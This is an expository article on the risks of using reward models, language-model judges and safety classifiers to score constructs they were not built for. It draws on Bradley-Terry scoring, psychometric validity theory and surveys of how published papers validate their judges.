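# Using reward models and automated judges to score properties they were not built to measure

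## What reward models and automated judges measure, and what off-label use means

Developers of language models have to grade far more text than people can read, so they use three kinds of model to do much of the grading. A reward model learns from people's (or AI systems') choices between responses and gives each response a number for how much people would prefer it. A language-model judge is a general language model that grades or compares outputs by a criterion written in its instructions, sometimes after extra training in grading. A safety classifier labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless under a fixed list of categories. "Evaluator" covers all three where the difference does not matter.

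Helpfulness, harmlessness and fairness are what psychologists call constructs, properties that nobody can observe directly and that a score can only represent. Developers usually design an evaluator to measure one construct. Other people then often use it to measure a different one, because that takes less work than collecting labels to build a new evaluator. Whether its scores are still meaningful for the new construct depends a good deal on how the evaluator produces those scores.

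### How a reward model gets its scores

Reward models are trained on comparisons between responses. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, hired labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same prompt x. The reward model was a language model with its final layer removed, modified to output a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y.

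The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a labeler prefers y⁺ to y⁻ at

exp(r(x, y⁺)) / [exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))].

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, y⁺)), as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does, turns this into σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Training then looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the loss

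−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference is 2, so the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of σ(2), about 0.88, and the loss (in natural logarithms) is about 0.13. If the labeler had picked the other response, the probability of that choice would be only about 0.12, the loss would be about 2.13, and training would strongly push the first score down and the second up. Adding 10 to both scores gives 13 and 11, which leaves the difference, the probability and the loss unchanged.

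The formula has no term for helpfulness or any other construct, so the construct enters only through the labels. The InstructGPT team asked labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned a different priority from the one used in the evaluations. The labels also depend on who gives them. In a side experiment, the team trained reward models on labels from four fifths of the labelers at a time, and the models predicted 72.4% of those labelers' choices and 69.6% of the remaining labelers' choices. This small drop is reassuring for the original use, but changing the instructions can matter much more. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova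 (2026) found that models they trained on helpfulness choices differed substantially on most tasks from those they trained on harmlessness choices.

### Why the scores have no common zero

The "add 10" trick works for any amount, and the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. Take a reward model r and any function c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

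r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The constant cancels in every pair, so r and r′ have the same loss on any set of same-prompt comparisons. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two such functions as equivalent and describe the ambiguity as a well-known under-specification of this family of models. They also show that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal language model in the usual form of reinforcement learning. The ambiguity therefore does no harm in the job reward models were built for, which is presumably why it bothers so few people.

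It starts to cost something when a user compares scores across prompts. Here are two invented reward models that no set of same-prompt comparisons could tell apart:

| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe, good answer | 3 | 3 |
| Bread recipe, poor answer | 1 | 1 |
| Question about a drug dose, careful answer | 1 | 5 |
| Question about a drug dose, reckless answer | −1 | 3 |

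Model B gives the same scores as model A, except that it adds 4 to every response about the drug dose. A filter that counts scores above 0 as "safe" blocks the reckless answer if it uses model A but allows it if it uses model B, which gives that answer the same score as the good bread recipe. The average score over the four responses is 1 for model A and 3 for model B, and neither is wrong, because the training data doesn't determine what the average should be.

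A user can compare two chatbots' mean scores if both answered the same prompts, because each prompt's constant appears in both means and cancels in the difference. The constants do not cancel if the user reads a mean as an absolute level ("this model scores 1.8 on safety"), compares means across different sets of prompts, or reports the share of responses above a cut-off. Even when the constants cancel, the comparison covers only whatever construct the labelers had in mind.

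The InstructGPT team shifted all scores by the same amount so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. This did not change the offsets between prompts.

Trained reward models behave somewhat better than their loss guarantees. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models and tested whether a simple linear model could predict the average reward from the prompt alone. The average includes the arbitrary constant, so it need not be predictable, but for one widely available reward model the predictions explained between 46% and 59% of the variance. They tentatively suggest that seeing many prompts and only a few responses to each may push a reward model towards a single scale. That is plausible, but rewards can be predictable from the prompt without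 being comparable across prompts. If a reward model added 4 points to every response to a medical question, the offset would be easy to predict but would still make a single threshold unreliable across topics.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled responses to 378 prompts, kept the 30% with the highest raw reward-model scores, and checked how helpful human raters had found them on a scale from 0 to 4. Across six reward models, the selected sets had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted each prompt's typical score before selecting. This kept the ranking of responses within each prompt the same, but the selected sets' average ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. So the prompt-level part of the score carried information about quality, at least on that dataset.

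Their other results give less support for using a single cut-off. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses on one half of the first dataset kept 46% to 60% on a second dataset. Part of that increase may reflect real differences between the datasets, whose responses came from different sources and were rated by different people in different ways. But on the second dataset, between 34% and 64% of the variation in the models' scores lay between prompts, while essentially none of the variation in the human ratings did. Three of the six models had learned from absolute ratings, to which the cancellation argument does not apply. At least two of those three must be among the five models whose thresholds kept more responses on the second dataset, so training on absolute ratings evidently does not make a cut-off transfer between datasets either.

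Offsets can also depend on features of the prompt that no user would want to influence which responses pass a threshold. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test in which a reward model scored the same response under prompts that differed only in a demographic detail, and gave systematically higher rewards under the white and male versions. This constant preference doesn't affect training that compares responses only within a prompt, but it would affect a filter that applies one cut-off to all prompts.

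Several remedies exist, and all of them add information that ordinary preference pairs lack. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that comparisons need not, in theory, be limited to a single prompt. Asking labelers to compare responses across prompts would fix the prompts' offsets relative to one another. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, instead let labelers reject every response. The score then becomes the log-odds of choosing a response over choosing none, so a score above zero means the response is acceptable for that prompt. The standard can differ between prompts, since they assume that people judge answers to factual questions more strictly than answers to creative ones. They proposed this method because a system that always returns the best of N candidates can return a bad response when all the candidates are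 bad. In their experiments, such failures more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32, and a threshold on the new score cut them by 70%. For reward models already in use, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step that converts scores into probabilities before they control a safety gate. Calibrating for safety requires examples with safety labels, so the user still has to collect the evidence about safety that the preference data lacked.

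### How judges and safety classifiers differ

A language-model judge needs no preference data of its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints an early and influential judging prompt, which asks for an impartial comparison of two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and tells the judge to ignore the answers' length and order. A user can turn this kind of judge into a safety judge by rewriting the prompt. A judge can also grade one response at a time, which Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, calls pointwise rather than pairwise scoring.

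Rewriting a judge's instruction changes the criterion but does not necessarily remove the biases the judge learned in training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most judges at the time favoured whichever answer came first, and it also described a bias towards long answers. Those judges were much weaker models than today's, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) still finds a length bias. This bias now varies by model family, so a correction that works for one provider's judge may fail for another's. A finding from *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) is more worrying for reuse, because making the written criteria more or less detailed hardly changed how the judges scored.

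Instructing a judge to use an absolute scale does not guarantee that its grades share a zero point across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also had two current commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, grade responses with a single digit. On the dataset where human ratings barely varied between prompts, about half of the variation in the judges' grades was between prompts.

Safety classifiers have a different weak point because their labels depend on the developer's categories and guidelines. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes one of the best-known early examples, built from a taxonomy of risks, which supplies the classifier's classes, and guidelines for what is and isn't allowed in each. The classifier labels each item without comparing it to others, using a cut-off that comes with the product. "Safe" means that the item falls into none of these categories under these guidelines,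 so a wrong sum in a child's homework counts as safe. The categories can also change between versions. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), the Llama Guard family moved from six categories to a taxonomy of 13 hazards, with training and testing under the same list each time. Lists differ so much between developers that *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) rules out a head-to-head comparison between its own classifier and several well-known ones.

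Some newer systems combine features of classifiers and judges. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents models that label content under a policy the user supplies, so the categories are not fixed. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better.

### Three ways to go off-label

Doctors prescribe a drug off-label when they give it for a condition, patient group or dose outside its approved labelling, and this can be good medicine. Similarly, off-label use of an evaluator means using it for a construct, kind of input or decision for which it was neither built nor validated. Each of these three changes can happen without the others.

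With a new construct, the user takes the score to measure a different property, though the text and the decision may stay the same. For example, a team might report the score of a reward model trained on general preferences as a measure of safety. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) used one general preference model to assess both safety and helpfulness.

Off-label use can involve a new kind of input even when the construct stays the same. For example, a company might take a classifier that detects harmful chat messages in English and run it on a coding agent's action logs. "Harmful" may mean the same thing in both places, but the signs of harm look quite different in a list of shell commands.

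The third change, using the scores for a new decision, is the easiest to overlook because the evaluator and the material it scores can stay the same. For example, a reward model that reliably picks the best of five draft replies to a customer might then be used to decide whether that draft is good enough to send. Picking the best draft requires only score differences within a prompt, but deciding whether to send it requires a meaningful zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not set.

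Real cases often combine these. A benchmark that reports a helpfulness model's average score as a safety level changes both the construct and the decision, and each change needs its own evidence.

Calling a use off-label means that evidence for it is missing, not that the scores are wrong. Scores mislead when there is a construct mismatch, meaning that the property driving them differs from the one the user believes they measure. An off-label use may have no mismatch, in which case a careful validation study brings it on-label. A use the developers intended can also have a mismatch, as when a judge meant to grade accuracy rewards length while its user believes it is grading accuracy.

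### Noise and over-optimisation

People often confuse off-label use with two other problems that need different remedies. The first is noise. A judge that gives the same answer a 3, then a 5, then a 4 has poor reliability, meaning that repeated measurements disagree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard division from measurement theory, in which random error concerns reliability and systematic error concerns validity, or how well evidence and theory support a given reading and use of a score. Averaging removes much of the random error (the Claude grades above were means of ten draws), but it doesn't correct a mismatch between the property a judge is supposed to score and the one it actually scores. Averaging ten draws from a "safety" judge that in fact grades politeness gives a more precise measure of politeness.

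Over-optimisation is a separate problem from off-label use. It can arise when developers use one evaluator as both the training reward and the final metric for the same construct. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training reinforces whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards, so the metric rises even where quality does not. An independent measure of the same construct would expose over-optimisation, whereas off-label use requires evidence about the new construct, input or decision.

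The boundary is not always clear, because an evaluator can end up scoring a new kind of input without anyone choosing to give it one. This happens when heavy optimisation pushes a language model towards text unlike anything the labelers compared. The usual training recipe penalises such drift, partly to keep the model close to the text on which the reward model is accurate, according to Rafailov and colleagues.

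## What validity theory says about giving a test a new use

Schools and employers were putting tests to new uses long before reward models existed. A school that bought a mathematics test to place pupils in next year's courses may later want to use the same scores to decide who repeats a year or which teachers are doing well. Since the 1950s, psychologists and educational researchers have studied and argued about what evidence a school needs before it does this.

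Validity theory was developed for tests that people take, but it isn't limited to them. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) used "score" to mean any summary of consistent behaviour or attributes, including attributes of objects, such as the quality of artistic products. A number that rates the quality of a chatbot's reply fits that definition.

### What a validation study validates

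An employer can check whether a test identifies good salespeople by hiring some, waiting a year and counting their sales. Researchers can't check a test of anxiety or helpfulness this way, because no single observation establishes how anxious a person is or how helpful a reply was. Cronbach and Meehl addressed this harder case in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). In their account, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws that relate it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. Researchers validate an interpretation of test scores by deriving predictions from the network and checking whether the scores match them.

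In their example, scores on a test, X, correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation as a fact about sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety has to be weighed against other explanations. For example, X might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students could sweat over a failed exam too. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety explains this pattern much better than ambition does.

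A reward model's agreement with its labelers' choices is like the sweating result. It is a fact about choices, and the claim that the model measures helpfulness already goes beyond it. The claim that the model measures safety goes further, and there are other possible explanations for the score. It might follow fluency, length, or how eagerly a reply complies with the request. The developer's evidence about helpfulness doesn't rule these out, and some of it supports them, because people often find an eager, fluent reply more helpful.

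Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same test can support one inference but not another. They required evidence that a test supports an inference, and until that evidence was available, they treated the test's scores only as suggestions that other evidence had to confirm.

Cronbach and Meehl did allow that evidence for some of a test's scores can lend a little support to the others. Their example was the Strong Vocational Interest Blank, a questionnaire that compares a person's interests with those of people in many occupations. If one of its scores predicted careers, they thought, this would be little evidence for the others. But if thirty scores did, it would be quibbling to give the thirty-first no credit, because the same theory underlies them all. By the same reasoning, if a recipe for building evaluators had worked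 for thirty criteria, there would be some reason to trust it on the next, but a model's success on helpfulness alone gives very little reason to trust it on safety.

### Who owes the evidence

Messick treated validity as a property of what scores mean and of the actions people base on them, "not a property of the test or assessment as such". He described two threats to validity. A test can leave out important parts of the construct, which he called construct underrepresentation, or its scores can respond to things unrelated to the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. A helpfulness score read as a safety score is likely to have both problems. It may leave out harm to people who aren't in the conversation, and it responds to tone, completeness and readiness to comply.

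Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct the test is meant to measure. In Messick's example, skill in explaining mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had defined. Reusing a test can therefore turn signal into contamination even when the scores stay the same. For example, clear, complete instructions deserve a high helpfulness score, but when the request is for help with a poisoning, those same qualities make the response harmful.

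The testing profession's rulebook is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition requires developers to supply evidence for the uses they intend and to warn users against likely interpretations that nobody has evaluated or that the evidence contradicts. Standard 1.4 covers other uses: "it is incumbent on the user to justify the new interpretation for that use", with new evidence if necessary. The *Standards* gives the example of a mathematics test, where evidence that it places pupils in the right course does not show that it should be used to decide promotions or evaluate teachers.

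If Standard 1.4 is applied to evaluators, a team that downloads a reward model and publishes its average scores as safety levels is responsible for justifying that interpretation. A developer who never claimed that the model measured safety owes at most a warning.

The words "if necessary" leave room for judgement. How much new evidence a user needs depends on how similar earlier uses are to the new one and how good the existing data are. In employment testing, pooled results from many earlier studies can be a better guide than one small local study. But pooling requires earlier studies of similar situations, and the first team to use a helpfulness model's scores as a measure of safety has no such studies to pool.

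The 2014 edition of the *Standards* predates language-model judges, but it mentions computers that score essays. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) introduced the committee that is to revise it. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents asked for the new edition to cover AI and automation.

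Messick is also the main source of the idea that the consequences of using a test bear on its validity, but they do so only when they result from a flaw in the measurement. Suppose a filter built on a reward model blocks more replies to one group of users than to another. If those replies really are more dangerous, the company is interpreting the scores correctly, and whether to block the replies is a policy question. If the scores fall because of a demographic detail in the prompt, like the one that shifted rewards for identical responses in the test described earlier, the unequal blocking results from irrelevant variance and counts against the company's interpretation. AERA, APA and NCME make the same distinction.

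### Five sources of evidence

The *Standards* groups validity evidence by source and states that the groups are not separate types of validity. Consequences are one of the five sources, and each of the other four suggests something to check before using a helpfulness model as a safety model.

The associations single out content as especially important when a test is given a new use, so the user would start there. To use a reward model to score safety, they would check whether the comparisons used to train it include prompts that raise safety concerns. A model trained on comparisons about recipes and cover letters can't have learned much about drug doses from them.

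Evidence can also come from response processes, meaning how test takers produce their answers and how examiners arrive at their marks. If handwriting influences examiners who are supposed to mark an essay's content, their marks are a less valid measure of that content. An answer's length can influence a language-model judge in the same way.

Internal structure concerns how the parts of a score relate to each other. Suppose a safety score combines marks for violence, self-harm and privacy, and the marks always rise and fall together. This suggests a problem if the user's theory treats the three as separate risks, but it supports the score if the theory says they reflect one underlying quality.

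The last source of validity evidence is relations to other variables. A score should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent evidence), agree less with measures of different constructs (discriminant evidence) and predict the outcomes it ought to predict.

The associations require support for every claim that an interpretation rests on, but none of the five is compulsory. They add that strong support for one claim doesn't reduce the need for evidence on the rest. A user has to know what the claims are to apply this rule.

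### One reuse, written out as an argument

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a two-step procedure. The test user writes down the whole chain of claims that leads from a performance to a decision, then checks how plausible each one is. Kane sorts the claims into scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

Suppose a company owns a reward model that learned from choices about helpfulness. It sends a chatbot's reply to the customer whenever the reply scores above 1, on the ground that "this helpfulness score shows the response is safe". Written out, the argument looks like this:

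| Link | What has to be true | Does the original validation cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The number reflects how much labelers would prefer this reply for its helpfulness | Yes, relative to other replies to the same prompt |
| Generalisation | Other labelers, and other prompts of this kind, would give much the same result | In part: for the kinds of labeler and prompt that the developer sampled |
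| Extrapolation | Replies that people find more helpful are also safer | **No** |
| Decision | Replies above 1 are safe enough to send, and holding back the others does more good than harm | **No** |

The scoring link still holds because the company hasn't changed the model. For generalisation, the developer may have a check like the InstructGPT team's, which tested its model on labelers whose choices the model had never seen. But such a check covers everyday prompts in the proportions the developer collected them. Dangerous requests may be rare among them, and requests disguised to look innocent may be missing.

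In the original use, the extrapolation link ran from labelers' choices to what real users would find helpful, and the developer may have tested it thoroughly. The company now needs a link from helpfulness to safety, which is a different claim that evidence for the old link can't support. For some reward models, the new claim is probably false in the cases that matter. Under the InstructGPT team's training instructions, for example, a full answer to a dangerous question could rank above a refusal.

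The decision link fails for two reasons. A cut-off at 1 needs a scale with a fixed zero, which same-prompt comparisons don't supply. The company also has to show that blocking helps. In an example from the *Standards*, a school district tests children for kindergarten readiness and turns away the low scorers. Even if the test accurately predicts who will struggle, turning those children away may be a mistake, because they might gain the most from attending. A filter could likewise correctly identify medical replies that carry some risk and still do harm by withholding them, if customers then follow worse advice from elsewhere.

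A smaller claim would need less evidence. If the company used the score only to choose the more helpful of two replies that had both passed a separate safety check, it could drop both the extrapolation to safety and the cut-off. If it wants to keep the claim about safety, it has to collect evidence for the missing links. Psychologists have had a method for testing extrapolation since 1959.

### A matrix for two constructs and two methods

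In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) observed that every test combines a trait with a method. Scores vary partly because people differ on the trait and partly because of the method used to measure it. With only one trait and one method, nobody can separate the trait's effect on scores from the method's.

Old data from a school include pupils' ratings of their classmates on several traits. The ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74. A word-association test was meant to measure the same traits, but its courtesy scores correlated only 0.13 with the classmates' courtesy ratings. The ratings appeared to measure distinct traits but seem to have mostly reflected a general opinion of each child. Edward Thorndike had called this a halo effect in 1920, after finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices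 correlated 0.63.

The remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulate all the correlations. Suppose a developer offers two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and independent raters score the same replies on both traits. Higher scores always mean more helpful or more harmless. **All the numbers in the next two tables are invented.** The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. Reliability for a reward model is the agreement between its scores for a reply and for a light rewording of it, and for people it is the agreement between two groups of raters.

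A sound pair of models might give this matrix:

| | Model: helpfulness | Model: harmlessness | People: helpfulness | People: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: helpfulness | (0.95) | | | |
| Model: harmlessness | 0.25 | (0.94) | | |
| People: helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.18 | (0.80) | |
| People: harmlessness | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.78) |

A pair with a construct mismatch might give this one:

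| | Model: helpfulness | Model: harmlessness | People: helpfulness | People: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: helpfulness | (0.95) | | | |
| Model: harmlessness | 0.85 | (0.94) | | |
| People: helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.58 | (0.80) | |
| People: harmlessness | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.78) |

Campbell and Fiske would first check that the correlation between the two measures of harmlessness is clearly above zero. In the mismatched pair it is 0.30, which is too large to attribute to chance with a thousand replies. A developer who published only this figure could present it as modest support.

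Next, 0.30 should be higher than the correlations that share neither construct nor method, which are 0.22 and 0.58. The harmlessness model fails this test because its scores correlate much more strongly with human ratings of helpfulness (0.58) than with human ratings of harmlessness (0.30), which indicates a mismatch. The sound pair passes, since 0.60 is higher than both 0.15 and 0.18.

The correlation of 0.30 should also be higher than the correlation between the two models, which share a method but are supposed to measure different constructs. That correlation is 0.85, so the harmlessness model fails again. The helpfulness model also fails this comparison (0.65 against 0.85), although its scores match people's judgments of helpfulness exactly as well as in the sound pair. Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were typical of research on individual differences. A failure here shows that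 two scores overlap too much, but not which one is at fault.

Their remaining requirement is that the constructs relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method measures them. Two constructs have only one relation between them, so comparing patterns requires a third construct, such as honesty.

Cronbach and Meehl squared correlations to estimate how much of a test's variance is relevant to the property it is meant to measure. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test correlates 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task, at least 36% can tentatively be considered relevant. The same method gives a rough estimate for the mismatched model. If harmlessness is independent of helpfulness (nearly so here, with a correlation of 0.20),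 at least 34% of the model's variance is irrelevant and perhaps as little as 9% is relevant.

A team that skips the second model and reads the helpfulness score as harmlessness does worse. The same scores then serve as both model measures, so the correlation between the two is 1. The supposed harmlessness score correlates 0.22 with people's judgments of harmlessness and 0.65 with their judgments of helpfulness.

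Campbell and Fiske stressed that "tests can be invalidated by too high correlations with other tests". Their classic example was a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.29 and 0.48 with subtests of mental alertness. The data therefore gave no reason to think of social intelligence as separate from mental alertness.

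The matrix depends on which replies are sampled. If every harmful reply in the sample is also useless, people's ratings of the two constructs might correlate 0.85, and the same correlation between the models' scores would be no cause for alarm. The informative replies are those that separate the constructs, such as expert instructions for something dangerous or a polite refusal that helps nobody. A person who scores both constructs in one sitting can also inflate the correlation through a halo effect.

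Another objection is that reward models learn from people's choices, so a model and a panel of raters are hardly independent methods. Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree. Whatever two methods share raises all the correlations between them, including those that appear to show validity. This makes 0.65 weaker evidence than it seems, but the comparison between 0.58 and 0.30 still holds.

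### Whether validity belongs to the test or to the use

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejected much of this tradition. It defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and "variations in the attribute causally produce variation in the measurement outcomes". The definition doesn't mention evidence, uses or consequences, so a bathroom scale that responds to weight is a valid measure of weight even if nobody has checked it. *Validity and Truth*, by the same three psychologists, reduces validity to the proposition that scores on test X measure attribute Y, which is either true or false.

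A reward model can be valid for measuring helpfulness but invalid for measuring safety, so both sides of the dispute agree that validity for one construct does not establish validity for another. Both would also reject the argument that a score measures safety because it correlates with safety. Nearly everything correlates a little with nearly everything else, so by that standard every test would measure almost anything.

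The *Standards* and Borsboom and colleagues disagree about a team that starts using a helpfulness model as a safety score with no evidence either way. Under the *Standards*, interpreting the score as a measure of safety is unwarranted until the team supplies evidence for it. For Borsboom and colleagues, the model already is or isn't valid for safety, and the team doesn't know which. The rule in the *Standards* is therefore about off-label use, while the causal definition is about construct mismatch.

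The *Standards* and the causal definition also disagree about scores that predict a property by coincidence. Suppose that in one company's logs the dangerous replies happen to be badly written, so a helpfulness score separates safe from unsafe replies fairly well. Under the *Standards*, the company can claim that the score predicts safety in these logs and support the claim with data. Under the causal definition, the score doesn't measure safety, because making a reply more dangerous without changing the quality of the writing wouldn't lower the score. The causal view seems more useful here, since it explains why a filter based on this score will miss dangerous replies that are well written.

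The disagreement is mostly about terminology when a model's scores are used for a new decision. Suppose a company has been using the scores to pick the best of five drafts and now wants to use them to decide whether a draft is good enough to send. Kane would count the new cut-off as part of what needs validating. Borsboom and colleagues would say the model is exactly as valid as before and treat the cut-off as a separate question about its use. Either way, someone has to find out how good the drafts just above the cut-off are.

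The causal definition has its own problem with a construct like safety, because it requires the attribute to exist. The safety of a reply depends on a list of harms, and developers' lists differ, whereas weight exists whatever anyone thinks about it. The definition works better with narrower attributes, such as whether a reply states a lethal dose, which is a fact about the text and can plainly affect a score.

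The two sides agree more about what researchers should do next than about how to define validity. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study how an attribute produces the scores, rather than concentrate on how the attribute relates to other attributes. Messick, whose theory they were attacking, thought that direct probes of the processes behind responses were possibly the most illuminating evidence. Such probes are hard to carry out on people, but with a reward model, a researcher can change one detail of a reply, such as a dose, and see how the score changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew on both views in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* and tested language-model judges in this way, with edits that either change the construct or leave it unchanged.

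### How the theory reached machine learning

Chen and colleagues credit Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's 2021 paper on fairness in computational systems with bringing this vocabulary into machine learning. Jacobs and Wallach split construct validity into seven dimensions, which Chehbouni and colleagues later applied to language-model judges. Any reader of the *Standards* would recognize content, convergent, discriminant, predictive and consequential validity, although Messick had warned against treating consequences as a separate kind of validity. The other two are face validity, which requires only that the measurements look plausible, and hypothesis validity, which requires that they support what researchers already believe about the construct. The list, as Chehbouni and colleagues present it, has no separate entry for response processes. That is unfortunate, because response processes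 are much easier to study in a model than in a person.

Chehbouni and colleagues also use a scheme by two political scientists, Robert Adcock and David Collier, that divides measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, which is everything people have in mind when they use a word like "safe". Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, a definition they are prepared to defend, such as "gives no practical help to someone who wants to injure others". They then turn the definition into measures, such as labeling instructions and a model that learns from the labels. The fourth level is the scores these measures produce. Under this scheme, a measurement is valid when the scores accurately reflect the definition.

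The developer of a helpfulness model started with the concept "helpful", defined it, wrote a set of instructions from the definition, and used them to produce a number. An off-label user takes that number as a measure of "safe", a concept that nobody took through those steps. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) built a reporting form for judges around the same steps, and it includes a question about whether anyone has validated reused criteria in their new context.

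Validity evidence can also fail to apply to a new use when the name of the construct stays the same. SummEval is a collection of news summaries with human ratings, and many researchers have used it to show that a language-model judge agrees with people. Its annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated each from 1 to 5 for fluency, defined as whether individual sentences were well-written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges on these ratings. One kept the definition but confused poor fluency with disfluency, a speech disorder. Another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The judges scored summaries singly or in pairs, on scales that included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. It is hard to say how much such a judge's fluency scores have in common with the annotators' ratings, even if the two correlate.

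Early work on judges relied mainly on correlations of this kind, so any flaws in the human ratings also affected its results. Cronbach and Meehl described this problem in 1955. They imagined researchers testing whether counting the dots in a drawing task reveals "compulsive rigidity", with a psychiatrist's ratings as the standard. The psychiatrist rates one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be no worse a sign of rigidity than straightening a blotter, so when the test and the psychiatrist disagree, there is no obvious reason to side with the psychiatrist.

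They also thought that a test could become more trustworthy than the standard first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. Nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch, because its readings made other laws of nature more regular. A language-model judge might likewise become more trustworthy than its human raters, but it would need similar successes, beyond its agreement with people.

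Later writers have extended the theory from evaluators to whole benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines the statistical models that researchers use to extract a few underlying abilities from many benchmark results, much as psychologists do with people's test scores. Applied to language models, these methods tend to produce a dominant factor that looks like general ability but appears to be a proxy for model size. Kearns built an alternative that lets size inform abilities while keeping the two separate and allowing for measurement error. It removed the dominant factor, and its ability estimates predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate model size to performance.

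## Surveys of published papers: how often evaluators are used without checks

Most researchers who use a language-model judge do not report checking it against human judgments. In the largest survey so far, 425 of 679 such papers (63%) gave no comparison. Researchers in some specialised fields check more often, but frequently not on the material where a judge is most likely to fail. Nobody seems to have counted how often people use evaluators to score properties they were not built to measure.

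### Judges at four conferences

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) collected 14,171 papers from four language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 to find out how researchers evaluate natural language generation (NLG). NLG covers tasks such as dialogue, translation and summarisation.

Three open language models read every paper and answered whether it dealt with natural language generation (NLG), used automatic metrics, used language models as judges, and included human evaluation. The team used the majority answer to each question. A fourth model then checked the answers for the NLG papers against the full text. The team dropped tasks whose output a computer can verify, such as program code, and kept the 30 most common of the rest, which left 3,334 papers.

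The human check matters here because the survey used language models to find out whether people check language models. Eleven researchers annotated 110 papers, with two reading each paper and a third settling disagreements. On whether a paper used a judge, the final extraction matched the human answer 95% of the time, while the two human readers matched each other 89% of the time. The mistakes were almost all false positives, so the 679 papers counted as using a judge probably include a few that did not. Readers also checked 120 papers that the models had rejected as not being about NLG, and both readers agreed with the rejection for 117 of them.

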